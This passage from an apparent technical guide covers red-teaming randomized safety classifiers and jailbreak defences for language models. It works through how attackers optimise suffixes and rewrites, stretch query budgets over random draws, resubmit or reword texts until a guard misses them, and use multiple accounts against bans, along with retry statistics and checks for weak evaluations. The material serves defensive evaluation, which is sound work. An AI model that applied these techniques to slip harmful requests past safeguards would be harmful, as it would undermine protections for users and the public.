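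In reinforcement learning, the attacking model's weights change as it learns which texts earn a high reward. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions for each task, with five attempts per session, and recorded the best score of the five. A randomized guard would make that best score unreliable. If the guard had a 10% chance of missing each attempt, 41% of sessions would contain at least one miss, and the model would learn from differences due only to luck. Rewarding the average score over several draws of the random preprocessing avoids this. The training method compares sessions with one another, so scoring all sessions for a task on the same draws should remove some of the remaining noise.

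The reward must also measure the attack's intended goal. Against one defence, the attacking model learned to repeat a target phrase many times because this made the chatbot more likely to echo it. This raised the score without revealing anything useful about the defence. For a safety classifier, the reward should include a check that the text is still harmful.

Human testers need the least technical access. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, and 29 of its scenarios were also used for the automated search. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried a scenario and the search ran only once. But of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, one still did slightly better than the search, with 75%, and the other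 two did worse.

A single random verdict can mislead a human tester as easily as an automated search. The tester may abandon a good idea because the classifier flagged it once, or spend an hour refining a poor text that got through once. An evaluator can help by running each text through the randomized classifier, say, 20 times and showing testers how often it was missed.

The choice of attack family should depend on the defence. Masking leaves usable gradients, so token search is a reasonable place to start. Against a paraphraser, whole-request rewrites by a language model or a person are more likely to succeed, because they can rely on meaning that the paraphraser tries to preserve.

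### Scoring candidates on the same draws

Suppose the masking guard misses 40% of the copies of text A and 45% of the copies of text B. A majority vote over 11 copies then misses A 25% of the time and B 37% of the time, so the attacker wants to be able to detect a difference of five percentage points between single copies.

With separate draws for each text, the variance of the estimated difference after m draws is

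(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55)/m = 0.4875/m.

The attacker needs 780 draws per text, or 1,560 classifier calls for the two texts, to reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, half the true difference. Most of that noise comes from the masks. Some masks hide the harmful words and make any text easy for the classifier to miss, and one text may by chance get more of these masks than the other.

The attacker can cancel much of this luck by applying the same masks to both texts. If A and B differ in one token, every pattern that masks that token turns them into identical copies, so a quarter of the draws give exactly the same result. Many of the rest will give the same verdict too. Suppose the guard misses B but flags A on 6% of the masks, and does the reverse on 1%. The average difference is still five points, but its variance is now

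(0.07 − 0.05²)/m = 0.0675/m.

That takes 108 draws per text, or 216 calls, about a seventh as many as before.

Using the same random seed for texts A and B doesn't always pair their random choices. If B has an extra word near the beginning, the random number that decided whether to mask the ninth word of A may apply to a different word in B. The evaluator should attach each random choice to a matching place in the two texts. For a paraphraser that may be impossible, because the two outputs can diverge after the first few words even with the same seed. A pilot of a few dozen shared draws will show how often the verdicts differ, and so how much the pairing helps.

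Scoring two texts on the same random draws gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their miss rates, but doesn't improve the estimate of either miss rate. All the candidates may score well because the masks were favourable, so the attacker still needs new draws at the next step.

The search must also re-score the current best text on the new draws. Suppose the classifier misses a text in seven of ten draws, although the text's true miss rate is 40%, and the search stores that lucky score as the record to beat. A better text with a true miss rate of 50% will get eight or more misses only about 5% of the time, so the search stops improving even though better texts are available.

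### Spending few draws on poor candidates

Giving every candidate the same number of draws wastes draws on texts that a short test would rule out. An evaluator who already retests the best candidates in a second round can extend this to several rounds, each with fewer candidates and more draws per candidate than the last.

Take 64 rewrites of one harmful request, all still harmful, and suppose they fall into three groups:

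- 56 poor rewrites, each missed on 20% of copies, which get past a vote of 11 about 1% of the time;
- seven fair rewrites, each missed on 40% of copies, which get past the vote 25% of the time;
- one good rewrite, missed on 50% of copies, which gets past the vote 50% of the time.

The evaluator doesn't know which one is good but could search for it as follows, with each classifier call taking one masked copy as input.

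| Stage | Rewrites tested | Draws per rewrite | Classifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, keep the best 16 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Round 2, keep the best 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Round 3, keep the best 1 | 4 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Confirmation with 100 new verdicts | 1 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| **Total** | | | **4,172** |

The three rounds use 3,072 calls and find the good rewrite nearly nine times in ten. Spreading the same calls evenly would give each rewrite 48 draws and find the good one only about half the time. With so few draws, one of the seven fair rewrites would often look better than the good one by luck, though the poor rewrites would not. These figures assume separate draws for each rewrite, so sharing draws should improve both methods.

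Testing each rewrite on only one draw would be almost useless. On average the guard would miss 11 of the poor rewrites and three of the fair ones, and it would flag the good one half the time. An evaluator who picked at random among the misses would find the good rewrite between 3% and 4% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a blind guess.

The confirmation stage measures the miss probability without the selection bias that affects the winning score. It uses complete verdicts because the deployed guard returns complete verdicts. With 100 verdicts, the standard error for the good rewrite is five percentage points. Giving all 64 rewrites that many verdicts would take 70,400 calls, about 17 times the total in the table.

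An attacker who sees only the guard's verdicts can run the same three rounds by replacing each draw with one query. This takes 3,072 queries, and the guard has to classify 33,792 copies to answer them.

The attacker could also use this method at each step of a longer GCG search, scoring 512 candidates on one draw, the best 128 on four, the best 32 on 16 and the best eight on 64. Each round takes 512 calls, so a step takes 2,048 and a search of 500 steps takes about a million, four times as many as against a deterministic guard. The first round should use the classifier's scores on shared draws, since a single flag per candidate gives very little information.

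The search can recover when a step picks a candidate slightly worse than the best one, as long as most steps improve the text. If progress stalls, the evaluator can compare the current text with the one from 50 steps earlier on several hundred shared draws. If the text hasn't improved, the search needs more draws, better proposals or a fresh start.

### A white-box attack on randomized text defences

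In their full experiment, Chen and colleagues tested both deterministic and randomized defences, and the results differed sharply between the two. They used 50 harmful requests and three open chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and let the attacker append twenty tokens to each request. Their attack, which builds on GCG, computes the loss on the output of the whole defended system, keeps the tokens consistent, starts from suffixes that worked on earlier requests, and continues after its first apparent success. It can also run without gradients, which some of the defences block.

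The deterministic defences were a perplexity filter and three methods that add protective text to the prompt. With these defences, the chatbots refused between 0% and 2% of the requests under this attack. When the attacker instead prepared the suffixes against the undefended chatbots and then tried them on the defended ones, the same defences stopped the attack 70% to 100% of the time. Almost all of that apparent robustness was therefore due to the attacker not knowing the defence.

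The randomized defences did far better, with refusals on 62% to 88% of requests. They included SmoothLLM, random masking and random token replacement. The masking defence hides each token with probability 0.25, as in the running example, but a second model fills the gaps before the chatbot reads the prompt.

Chen and colleagues call these figures "loose upper bounds" on robustness, because randomness can obstruct the search for a suffix. According to their appendix, they designed the attack for deterministic defences, and it didn't converge reliably within 1,000 steps when a defence was highly random. They also warn against concluding from masking's higher score that it is safer than SmoothLLM. They think masking probably adds more randomness and so makes the attack less effective.

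The paper describes the attack and its budget but doesn't report whether the attack averaged each candidate's loss over several draws, or whether it scored competing candidates on the same draws. With a masking probability of 0.25, only about 0.3% of copies keep all twenty suffix tokens. If the attack scored each candidate on one fresh draw, it was comparing suffixes with different tokens masked, and may often have picked the one with the most favourable mask. That would explain the failure to converge, but we can't confirm this from the published description.

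Another attack in the same study uses no optimization and instead fills the prompt with five examples of the behaviour the attacker wants from the chatbot. Vicuna failed to refuse 34% of these prompts without a defence, 70% with random masking and 84% with random replacement. A defence can therefore hold up against a white-box search but do badly against a fixed prompt that nobody tuned to it. These prompts aren't short suffixes, so the result doesn't refute a claim about twenty-token attacks.

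All these percentages are less certain because Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases, whether or not it was harmful. That can make a randomized defence look worse than it is. In one of their examples, the defence turned a request for help breaking into a company's network into a request for help logging in, and the chatbot gave harmless instructions, which their rule would count as a successful attack. The 62% to 88% may be too high because the search was weak, or too low because some of the answers counted as successful attacks were harmless.

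Chen and colleagues also argue that the true robustness of their masked safety classifier must be far lower than measured. Their evidence is that it passes a dangerous question followed by a sentence telling the chatbot not to answer. But they accept elsewhere that the extra sentence may make the request benign, which weakens this evidence because a convincing counterexample would have to remain harmful.

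Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM also resists GCG attacks adapted to it. But that result covers only one family of attack, the one that random character changes obstruct most. As of December 2026, few if any published studies appear to have attacked a smoothed safety classifier for text while averaging over its random draws. Researchers have mostly tested the strongest text attacks against defences that don't randomize.

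### Adaptive search against four detectors

Nasr and colleagues provide the clearest results on how well gradient-free search works against separate text classifiers. They tested four detectors for prompt injection, which are malicious instructions hidden in the emails, files or web pages that an AI agent reads. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are fine-tuned versions of BERT, a small language model, and don't rely on randomness for protection. The fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product, and Nasr and colleagues don't indicate whether it uses randomness.

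The attacker saw each detector's flag and confidence score and could make 800 queries per scenario. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the hidden instruction despite the detector. The fixed attack in the table is a standard template from the benchmark. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
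|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive search beat it in 71% of scenarios with Gemini. It was the most resistant of the four detectors, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without a detector, so its resistance may come partly from flagging harmless text. Protect AI seems to make GPT-5 Mini easier to attack, but the figures in that row exclude scenarios where the detector removed the secret the attacker wanted, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

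The successful texts often looked like routine office instructions. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector couldn't flag such texts, especially out of context, without raising many more false alarms. Random masking wouldn't solve this problem, because a text that looks routine when complete will probably still look routine with a quarter of its words missing.

Successful searches with Gemini were also short, taking a median of 21 to 46 queries depending on the detector. If a randomized version of the most resistant detector forced the attacker to query each candidate 16 times, the median would rise from 46 queries to 736, which is still within the limit of 800. This assumes that the search would otherwise proceed in the same way, which only a test on a randomized detector could establish.

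## Counting repeated attempts by the attacker

If the guard makes fresh random choices for each verdict, an attacker who finds a text that the guard sometimes misses can resubmit it until it gets through. A low miss probability is therefore reassuring only if the attacker gets few tries.

### The retry formula

Let p be the miss probability of a particular text. The guard flags the text with probability 1 − p each time, and fresh draws are independent, so it flags the text N times in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of N verdicts is a miss is

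1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting the text through at least once in 100 tries, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. The table applies the formula to the running example, the guard that masks a quarter of the tokens and takes a majority vote over 11 copies.

| Per-copy detection rate | Miss probability per verdict | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
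| 0.9 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 11% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 7.8% | 56% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The guard looks almost perfect on a text with a per-copy detection rate of 0.9, but an attacker with 1,000 tries has about a one in four chance of getting that text through at least once.

Using more copies per verdict helps, but the number needed grows with the number of tries, N. At a detection rate of 0.6, a vote of 101 copies misses the text only about 2% of the time, but an attacker who tries 100 times still has a nearly 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping the attacker's chance of success below 5% over 1,000 tries would take roughly 370 copies per verdict, and the defender would have to run all of them on every user's text.

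The formula also works for a guard and a chatbot together. If one try has a 10% chance of getting past the guard and producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 65%.

The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 63% of requests after 100 tries each. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly sent unchanged requests to a chatbot. Attacks appeared to succeed on 100% of requests when the check only looked for refusal phrases, on 50% when a language model graded the answers, and on about 42% in an informal manual review. To limit this error, a person can check the first answer that the judge marks as harmful for each request and, if it is harmless, check the next marked answer.

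### Resubmission with random and fixed noise

In 2023, Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of resubmission on image classifiers, which they called the Nag Factor after research on children who nag until a parent gives in. The defence was randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the majority label. For each CIFAR-10 test picture, they ran the underlying classifier on 100,000 noisy copies, shuffled the results into groups of n, and treated each group's majority label as one verdict.

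They compared this with a version that resets the random seed before each verdict and so always uses the same noise. As the number of tries grew, the randomized version's accuracy fell while the fixed-seed version's stayed level. The randomized version did worse at every n they tested, including 100, the setting in the original defence. The attacker in this experiment didn't alter the pictures, so the loss came entirely from retries.

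Lucas and colleagues explain the result with an inequality that holds only on average. Let a be the chance that the randomized classifier labels a given picture correctly, and let d be 1 if the fixed-seed classifier labels it correctly and 0 if not. They state that a^N ≤ d for each picture. But if a = 0.9 and the fixed noise happens to fool the classifier, then d is 0 while a^10 is 0.35. The correct argument averages over pictures and over the choice of seed. The average of d then equals the average of a, and a^N is never larger than a, so

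average of a^N ≤ average of d.

The inequality is strict when N is at least 2 and some pictures have a chance strictly between 0 and 1. An unlucky seed can still make the fixed version worse on a particular test set.

However, fixing the seed invalidates the defence's certificate. An attacker who learns the noise could also, in principle, search for a picture that beats the defence under that noise. The attacks that Lucas and colleagues tried did about equally well with and without a fixed seed once the vote included five or more copies.

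Repeating a request can also help the attacker when a language model samples its safety verdict. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied SAGE, a defence that has the chatbot assess each request and answer it in a single generation, so every new try also resamples the safety decision. The paper compared SAGE with SelfDefend, which uses a separate model for the safety decision and always runs it at temperature zero. The attacker sent each of 100 disguised harmful requests 100 times, first with the chatbot at temperature one and then at zero. The table shows how many requests produced at least one harmful answer.

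| Chatbot | No defence | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

On the three smaller chatbots, turning off sampling stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded against SAGE, but few of those that had succeeded against the undefended chatbots. Temperature can also change how readily a chatbot complies, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of sampling on the verdict. Zhang and colleagues recommend screening with a separate, deterministic call, but they didn't measure how many harmless requests such a call would block.

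### Deriving the seed from the text

A designer might try to stop resubmission by computing the seed from the text and a secret key, so that the same text always gets the same verdict. *ADS-C* (2026), a defence against people who copy a classifier by training on its outputs, uses a similar idea. It argues that repeated queries can undo any defence that draws new randomness for each query, so it makes its changes a fixed function of the input. The drawback is that an input that gets a wrong answer once gets it every time.

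Privacy researchers have tried this defence too, in Diffix, a system that answers statistical questions about a database and adds noise to protect individuals. To stop people from averaging the noise away, *Diffix-Birch* (2018) computes part of it from a hash of the query's conditions combined with a secret value, so repeating a query returns the same noise. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) describes how an attacker can get around this with logically equivalent queries, each of which gets an independent noise sample. A later version, described in *Diffix Elm* (2022), restricts the query language so that users can't write the same query in different ways.

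A safety classifier can't restrict ordinary language like that. An attacker can add a comma, change a capital letter or swap in a synonym, and each version gets a new seed. If these edits barely change the smoothed score, N rewordings give the attacker the same 1 − (1 − p)^N chance of success as submitting one text N times to a guard that uses fresh draws. At a per-copy detection rate of 0.6, at least one of ten rewordings will get past the masking guard about 94% of the time.

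The successful version will then pass every time, which makes it more useful to share. If the defence made a new random draw for each attempt, a text with a 25% chance of being missed would work for only one in four of the people who copied it and tried it once.

The guard could normalise the text before computing the seed, so that trivial variants get the same verdict. Zhang and colleagues built a step that standardises Unicode characters, ignores capitalisation and collapses spaces, and ran it on 100 randomly altered versions of each request. It merged none of them, because the alterations also scrambled words and changed characters. To catch paraphrases, the guard would have to detect when two texts make the same request, and if it could do that reliably for harmful requests, it would have little need for random masks.

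A fixed seed also doesn't remove other sources of variation in hosted services. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026), identical reruns of a security test through production services changed 13.8% of the verdicts for one Gemini model and 8.1% for another.

### Random changes as an attack

Small random changes to a prompt can defeat a deterministic system as well. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) had chatbots always choose their most likely next word, so repeating the same prompt would not have helped the attacker. They made 25 versions of each harmful prompt by changing 5% of the characters or inserting a random string. This raised the attacker's success rate by up to 11 to 21 percentage points on the safety-trained Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models they tested. Changing characters worked better than inserting strings.

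Randomly altering the prompt and randomly sampling the answer have partly overlapping effects. When Vega and colleagues sampled the chatbots' answers at random, sending 25 altered versions of a prompt was usually less effective than sending the original 25 times. Deleting random characters still increased the attack's success on some models.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes the best-known attack of this kind. The attack scrambles letters within words, changes capitalisation and adds character noise, submitting new versions until the chatbot gives a harmful answer. It needs no gradients and no knowledge of the defence. SmoothLLM uses similar character noise to disrupt attacks on a chatbot.

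These experiments concern chatbots' own refusals, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 in front of Llama 3.1 8B. With 100 tries per request, repeating the plain request produced a harmful answer for 5 of 100 requests. Random character changes raised this to 16, and paraphrases to 52. An evaluator comparing a randomized guard with its deterministic counterpart therefore needs to test two attackers, one who resubmits the same text and one who rewords it each time. Testing only resubmission will make the deterministic guard look safer than it is.

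### Why one average rate misleads

The retry formula applies to a single text. Using an average miss rate over many texts usually gives the wrong answer, because the same few texts may account for most of the misses. For the made-up guard from earlier, putting the average miss rate of 18% into the formula gives 86% success over ten tries, but the true figure is 55%.

The error always goes in this direction, because the average of (1 − p)^N over different texts is at least as large as (1 − average p)^N. Zhang and colleagues' results show how large it can be. On Gemma 2, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual tries and Llama Guard 3 stopped 95.6%. If every request had the same chance of success, 100 tries would get 18 of 100 requests past SAGE and 99 past Llama Guard. The attacker actually got 12 past SAGE and 10 past Llama Guard. Llama Guard failed repeatedly on a few requests, while SAGE failed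 rarely on each of a larger number. An evaluation based on single tries would have made SAGE look much safer, although a persistent attacker got about the same number of requests past each defence.

Estimating a separate rate for each request from a few verdicts causes the opposite error. If the guard flags a text ten times out of ten, the formula predicts that even a million tries would fail, although the true miss probability could easily be 5%.

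There is an exact answer as long as N is no larger than the number of verdicts collected. If a text had s misses in M verdicts, the chance that a random choice of N of those verdicts includes at least one miss is

1 − C(M − s, N)/C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N verdicts from M. Averaging this over requests gives an unbiased estimate of success over N tries. It requires the verdicts to be separate attempts. Zhang and colleagues discovered that in an early run, the attack had sent one fixed prompt to a chatbot at temperature zero, so its hundred tries were really the same attempt repeated. They now count the distinct answers among the tries as a check. A guard that sends a standard refusal will also produce identical answers, so a low count is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that the test is faulty.

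### Predicting success over many tries

Running thousands of tries on every request can be too expensive, so researchers extrapolate from smaller tests. How quickly the chance that every try fails falls with the number of tries, N, depends on how success rates vary between requests. For a single request, it falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that the average over mathematics problems instead followed a power law, which falls much more slowly, because some problems had very low success rates. The distribution of success rates on harmful requests to leading chatbots had a similar shape. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* also found a power law and used it to forecast success at larger N from a tenth as many samples.

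Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a method called SABER. They assume that each request has a fixed success probability per try, and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution across requests. The Beta distribution is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many requests have success probabilities close to zero. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives, for large N,

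success over N tries ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. If the evaluator has already measured success over n tries, the factor containing β cancels:

success over N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success over n tries) · (n/N)^α.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 30% of requests within 100 tries, and the fitted α is 0.4. Increasing the limit to 1,000 tries multiplies the 70% failure rate by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40. The predicted failure rate is then 28%, so the predicted success rate is 72%.

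The shortcut is accurate only when n and N are large compared with β. In this example, α = 0.4 and 30% success at 100 tries imply a β of about 70, which is close to n = 100. The exact formula for this Beta distribution predicts about 66% success at 1,000 tries. Feng and colleagues correct the shortcut for such cases by adding β + (α − 1)/2 to both n and N. The average success probability per try is about 0.6%, and putting that average into the retry formula would have predicted 44% success at 100 tries and more than 99% at 1,000.

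A larger α means faster growth. With α = 0.8, going from 100 tries to 1,000 removes 84% of the remaining failures, while with α = 0.16 it removes only 31%. (Feng and colleagues remark in one place that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their own formula implies the reverse.)

SABER was tested on combinations of three attacks, two chatbots and two judges, with 10,000 tries on each of 159 harmful requests. From 100 tries per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed rate into the retry formula gave an average error of 12.04 points, because the formula predicts no chance of success for any request where all 100 tries failed. SABER's largest error was about six points, for random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, where it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Its remaining errors were more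 often underestimates than overestimates.

An attack's rank can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a trained suffix generator on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

SABER assumes that tries are independent, that each request's success probability stays constant, and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution across requests. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. It also implies that every request eventually succeeds. If a share π of requests can never succeed, the curve levels off at 1 − π, but 100 failed tries are too few to distinguish an impossible request from one that succeeds once in 10,000 tries.

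*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the fixed exponent. In tests on two Qwen chatbots with up to 10,000 tries, the exponent kept rising with N, so a fixed exponent would underestimate success. When extrapolating from 100 tries, the Beta method misjudged the share of unbroken requests by a factor of about 1.7 on one chatbot and 1.9 on the other. A model with a roughly log-normal success probability was off by a factor of 1.2. Biroli also notes that with a finite test set, the curve eventually depends on the single hardest request and falls exponentially, so extrapolation over a very large range may describe that request and not the system. Most of the experiment added noise to the chatbot's embeddings, so the exact exponents may not apply to attacks on text.

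Feng and colleagues studied chatbots, as did Biroli, and the Beta distribution may fit a guard that takes a vote less well. Voting pushes miss probabilities towards 0 or 1, and the combinations that failed the test of fit tended to have too many requests near those extremes. An evaluator who can run the guard does better to estimate each text's miss probability from the share of copies that the guard flags, as described earlier, and then apply the retry formula. But small errors in that share produce large errors in the attacker's estimated chance of success. If 1,100 copies of a text give a detection rate of 0.90, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.88 to 0.92. For a vote of 11 copies and 1,000 tries, the attacker's chance of success is 55% at the lower detection rate and 8% at the higher one. Texts near the attacker's budget limit need many more copies than the rest.

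### Searching longer or trying again

An attacker with limited computing power must divide it between improving a text and retrying it. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) studied this choice for five attacks on four open-weight chatbots. They kept the prompts from each stage of an attack, sampled many answers to them, and compared different ways of dividing the same amount of computing power. The randomness in their experiments comes from the main model's answers and not from a guard.

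Most attacks use nearly all their compute to optimize the prompt and then sample one answer. This is wasteful because one optimization step takes as much compute as sampling 35 to 392 answers, depending on the attack. Sampling more answers raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points with the same compute, or matched the original rate with as little as a hundredth of the compute. Sampling more also changed which chatbot looked safer. After 250 steps of GCG, with one answer per request, Gemma 3 1B gave a harmful answer to 20% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B to 37%. With 50 answers per request, the rates were 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama.

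The same calculation applies to a randomized guard. Suppose a step of the token search takes 2,048 classifier calls, as in the multi-round version of GCG described earlier. With 11 copies per verdict, the same number of calls would give the attacker 186 verdicts. If the current text has a per-copy detection rate of 0.8, at least one of 186 retries will succeed 89% of the time, so another search step is probably not worthwhile. At a detection rate of 0.9, that chance is only 5%, and searching further is better if it still lowers the detection rate.

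If the service limits retries, an attacker who has the classifier's weights can search longer on their own copy for a text that needs only a few retries to get past it.

### Rate limits and account bans

In practice, N is finite. Services can limit how many requests an account sends and suspend accounts that trigger too many flags. These controls can protect users without making the classifier more accurate. An evaluator can include them in a claim about the whole system, but should still measure the classifier's miss probability separately.

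Suppose a service closes an account after three flags, and an attacker can open A accounts. The attacker gets at most 3A failed tries. With one account, a text that the guard misses 25% of the time gets through in 58% of attacks. A text that it misses 0.03% of the time gets through in about one attack in 1,000, and the attacker would need nearly 800 accounts for a 50% chance of success. A ban is therefore most useful when the guard is already strong and new accounts are hard to open.

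A limit of 100 tries per day still allows one account 3,000 tries in a month, so it mainly delays a patient attacker. People can also share a text, and if 1,000 people each submit it once, the chance that at least one succeeds is the same as if one person submitted it 1,000 times. A per-account limit therefore doesn't bound N for the service as a whole.

Strict bans also affect people who have done nothing wrong. If a guard wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, someone who sends 2,000 messages a year can expect one false alarm. If the false alarms are independent, about 8% of such users would get at least three within the year and lose their accounts. Counting only flags from the same day would spare nearly all of them, but an attacker could stay below the limit by spreading attempts over several days.

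Mixing harmful requests with ordinary messages can make an account look less suspicious. Feng and colleagues extend their formula to this case. If a fraction h of the messages are attempts on one harmful request, N messages give about the same success rate as N × h attempts. An attacker who makes one attempt in every ten messages needs ten times as many messages but is otherwise no worse off, unless the service reacts to the total number of flags. An evaluator should therefore choose N from the number of attempts a determined attacker could make across accounts and over time, and show how the success rate changes if that estimate is ten times too low.

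## Checking whether the defence is strong or the attack weak

When an attack fails against a randomized guard, either the guard is robust or the attack was too weak to find a text that the guard would miss. Evaluators have often picked the wrong explanation. Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, and found that seven appeared robust because they spoiled the attacker's gradients. They broke six of the seven completely. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

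### Checks to run after a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reasons:

- a single step does better than many steps;
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones;
- an attacker with no limit on changes still fails sometimes;
- random sampling finds successes that the gradient attack missed;
- loosening the limit on changes doesn't raise success.

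Carlini and colleagues built a longer checklist around these signs in 2019. Both works are mainly about images, and some of the checks need to be adapted for text.

An evaluation should first confirm that the attack works on the undefended classifier. For the masking guard, this means running the same code with masking turned off and one copy per verdict. If the attack still fails, something other than masking is stopping it. The code may have a bug, or the classifier may be strong without masking. This check needs no changes for text.

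The evaluator can then increase the masking rate gradually. At a rate of 1%, a twenty-token suffix survives intact in about 82% of copies, so a suffix that beat the undefended classifier should still get past nearly every vote of 11 copies. If the attack's success rate falls sharply at 1%, the noise has probably disrupted the search for a suffix, because so little masking rarely damages the suffix itself. At the full rate of 25%, only 0.3% of copies keep the whole suffix, so an attack could fail because the masking damaged the suffix or because the noise disrupted the search.

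The attack's success rate should also level off as the attack gets more computing. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps. If success rises, the first attack stopped too early. For a randomized defence, the evaluator should also double the number of random draws per step. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that its attack on highly random text defences hadn't reliably converged after 1,000 steps, so it fails this check. In *DRIFT* (2025), going from 5 draws per step to 20 lowered the image defence's accuracy under attack by about 6 points at the tightest limit on changes to the image and by about 19 at the loosest. Going from 10 to 20 still lowered accuracy by 6 points at the loosest limit, so 20 draws were probably too few.

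Loosening the edit limit should never reduce the attack's success rate, because an attacker allowed to add forty tokens can still add only twenty. In practice, a text search can do worse with a longer suffix because it has far more combinations to try. A drop in the success rate therefore indicates a fault in the search. Starting the longer search from the best short suffix usually fixes it.

The unlimited attack needs the most care. An image attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so success should reach 100%. A text attacker with no limit can replace a harmful request with a soup recipe, which the guard should pass. This is a useful test of the attack code, and success should be close to 100% minus the guard's false alarm rate. But if the text has to stay harmful, even an unlimited attacker may fail, because a perfect classifier would flag every harmful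 text however it was worded.

White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, since a white-box attacker can run any black-box attack. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the two on each input, because equal averages can hide inputs on which only the black-box attack succeeds. A black-box win on images suggests that the defence is making the gradients unreliable, but on text it may only mean that token search works poorly, as Nasr and colleagues believe it currently does. Either way, the gradient attack has understated the guard's weakness, and the evaluator should count a request as broken if any attack breaks it. A black-box failure is less informative, because Carlini and colleagues found in 2019 that randomized models were the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks.

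A gradient attack should also beat random search. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred inputs. Against a randomized guard, most apparent successes may be luck, so the evaluator should retest them on new draws of the guard's randomness or run the search with that randomness fixed.

Passing every check doesn't prove that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues warn that there are probably completely ineffective defences that would pass all the checks on their list.

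### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

The checks so far look for symptoms of a weak attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose a more direct test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, which is to build a weakness into the classifier and see whether the attack finds it. For each test picture, they replace only the network's last layer, training the new one to separate slightly altered copies of the picture from copies at the edge of the permitted changes. The edge copies now get a different label from the original, so at least one successful attack is certain to exist. An attack that can't find one is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

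They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. In one case, the attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time because a setting let part of the network keep changing while the attack ran. After the researchers corrected the setting and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the weakness every time, and the defence's accuracy fell from a reported 60% to 1% or less.

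The test can miss some errors, and two flawed evaluations passed it. In one, the attack worked but aimed at the wrong labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random guessing found it more than three quarters of the time. To guard against this, Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. The evaluator then runs a random search on the same version. If the attack doesn't do substantially better, that is strong evidence that it is weak.

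To test an attack on text, an evaluator could plant a weakness in the masking guard by retraining its last layer so that each of 200 ordinary words lowers the harm score when it appears in a suffix, and five of them are enough for a masked copy to pass. If a suffix contained seven of these words, about three quarters of its masked copies would pass the classifier, but a random twenty-token suffix would almost never contain even five. If the attack can't find such a suffix with masking on, its failure against the original guard is weak evidence that the guard is robust. Even an attack that finds one might still miss a subtler weakness.

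### Fixing the random choices

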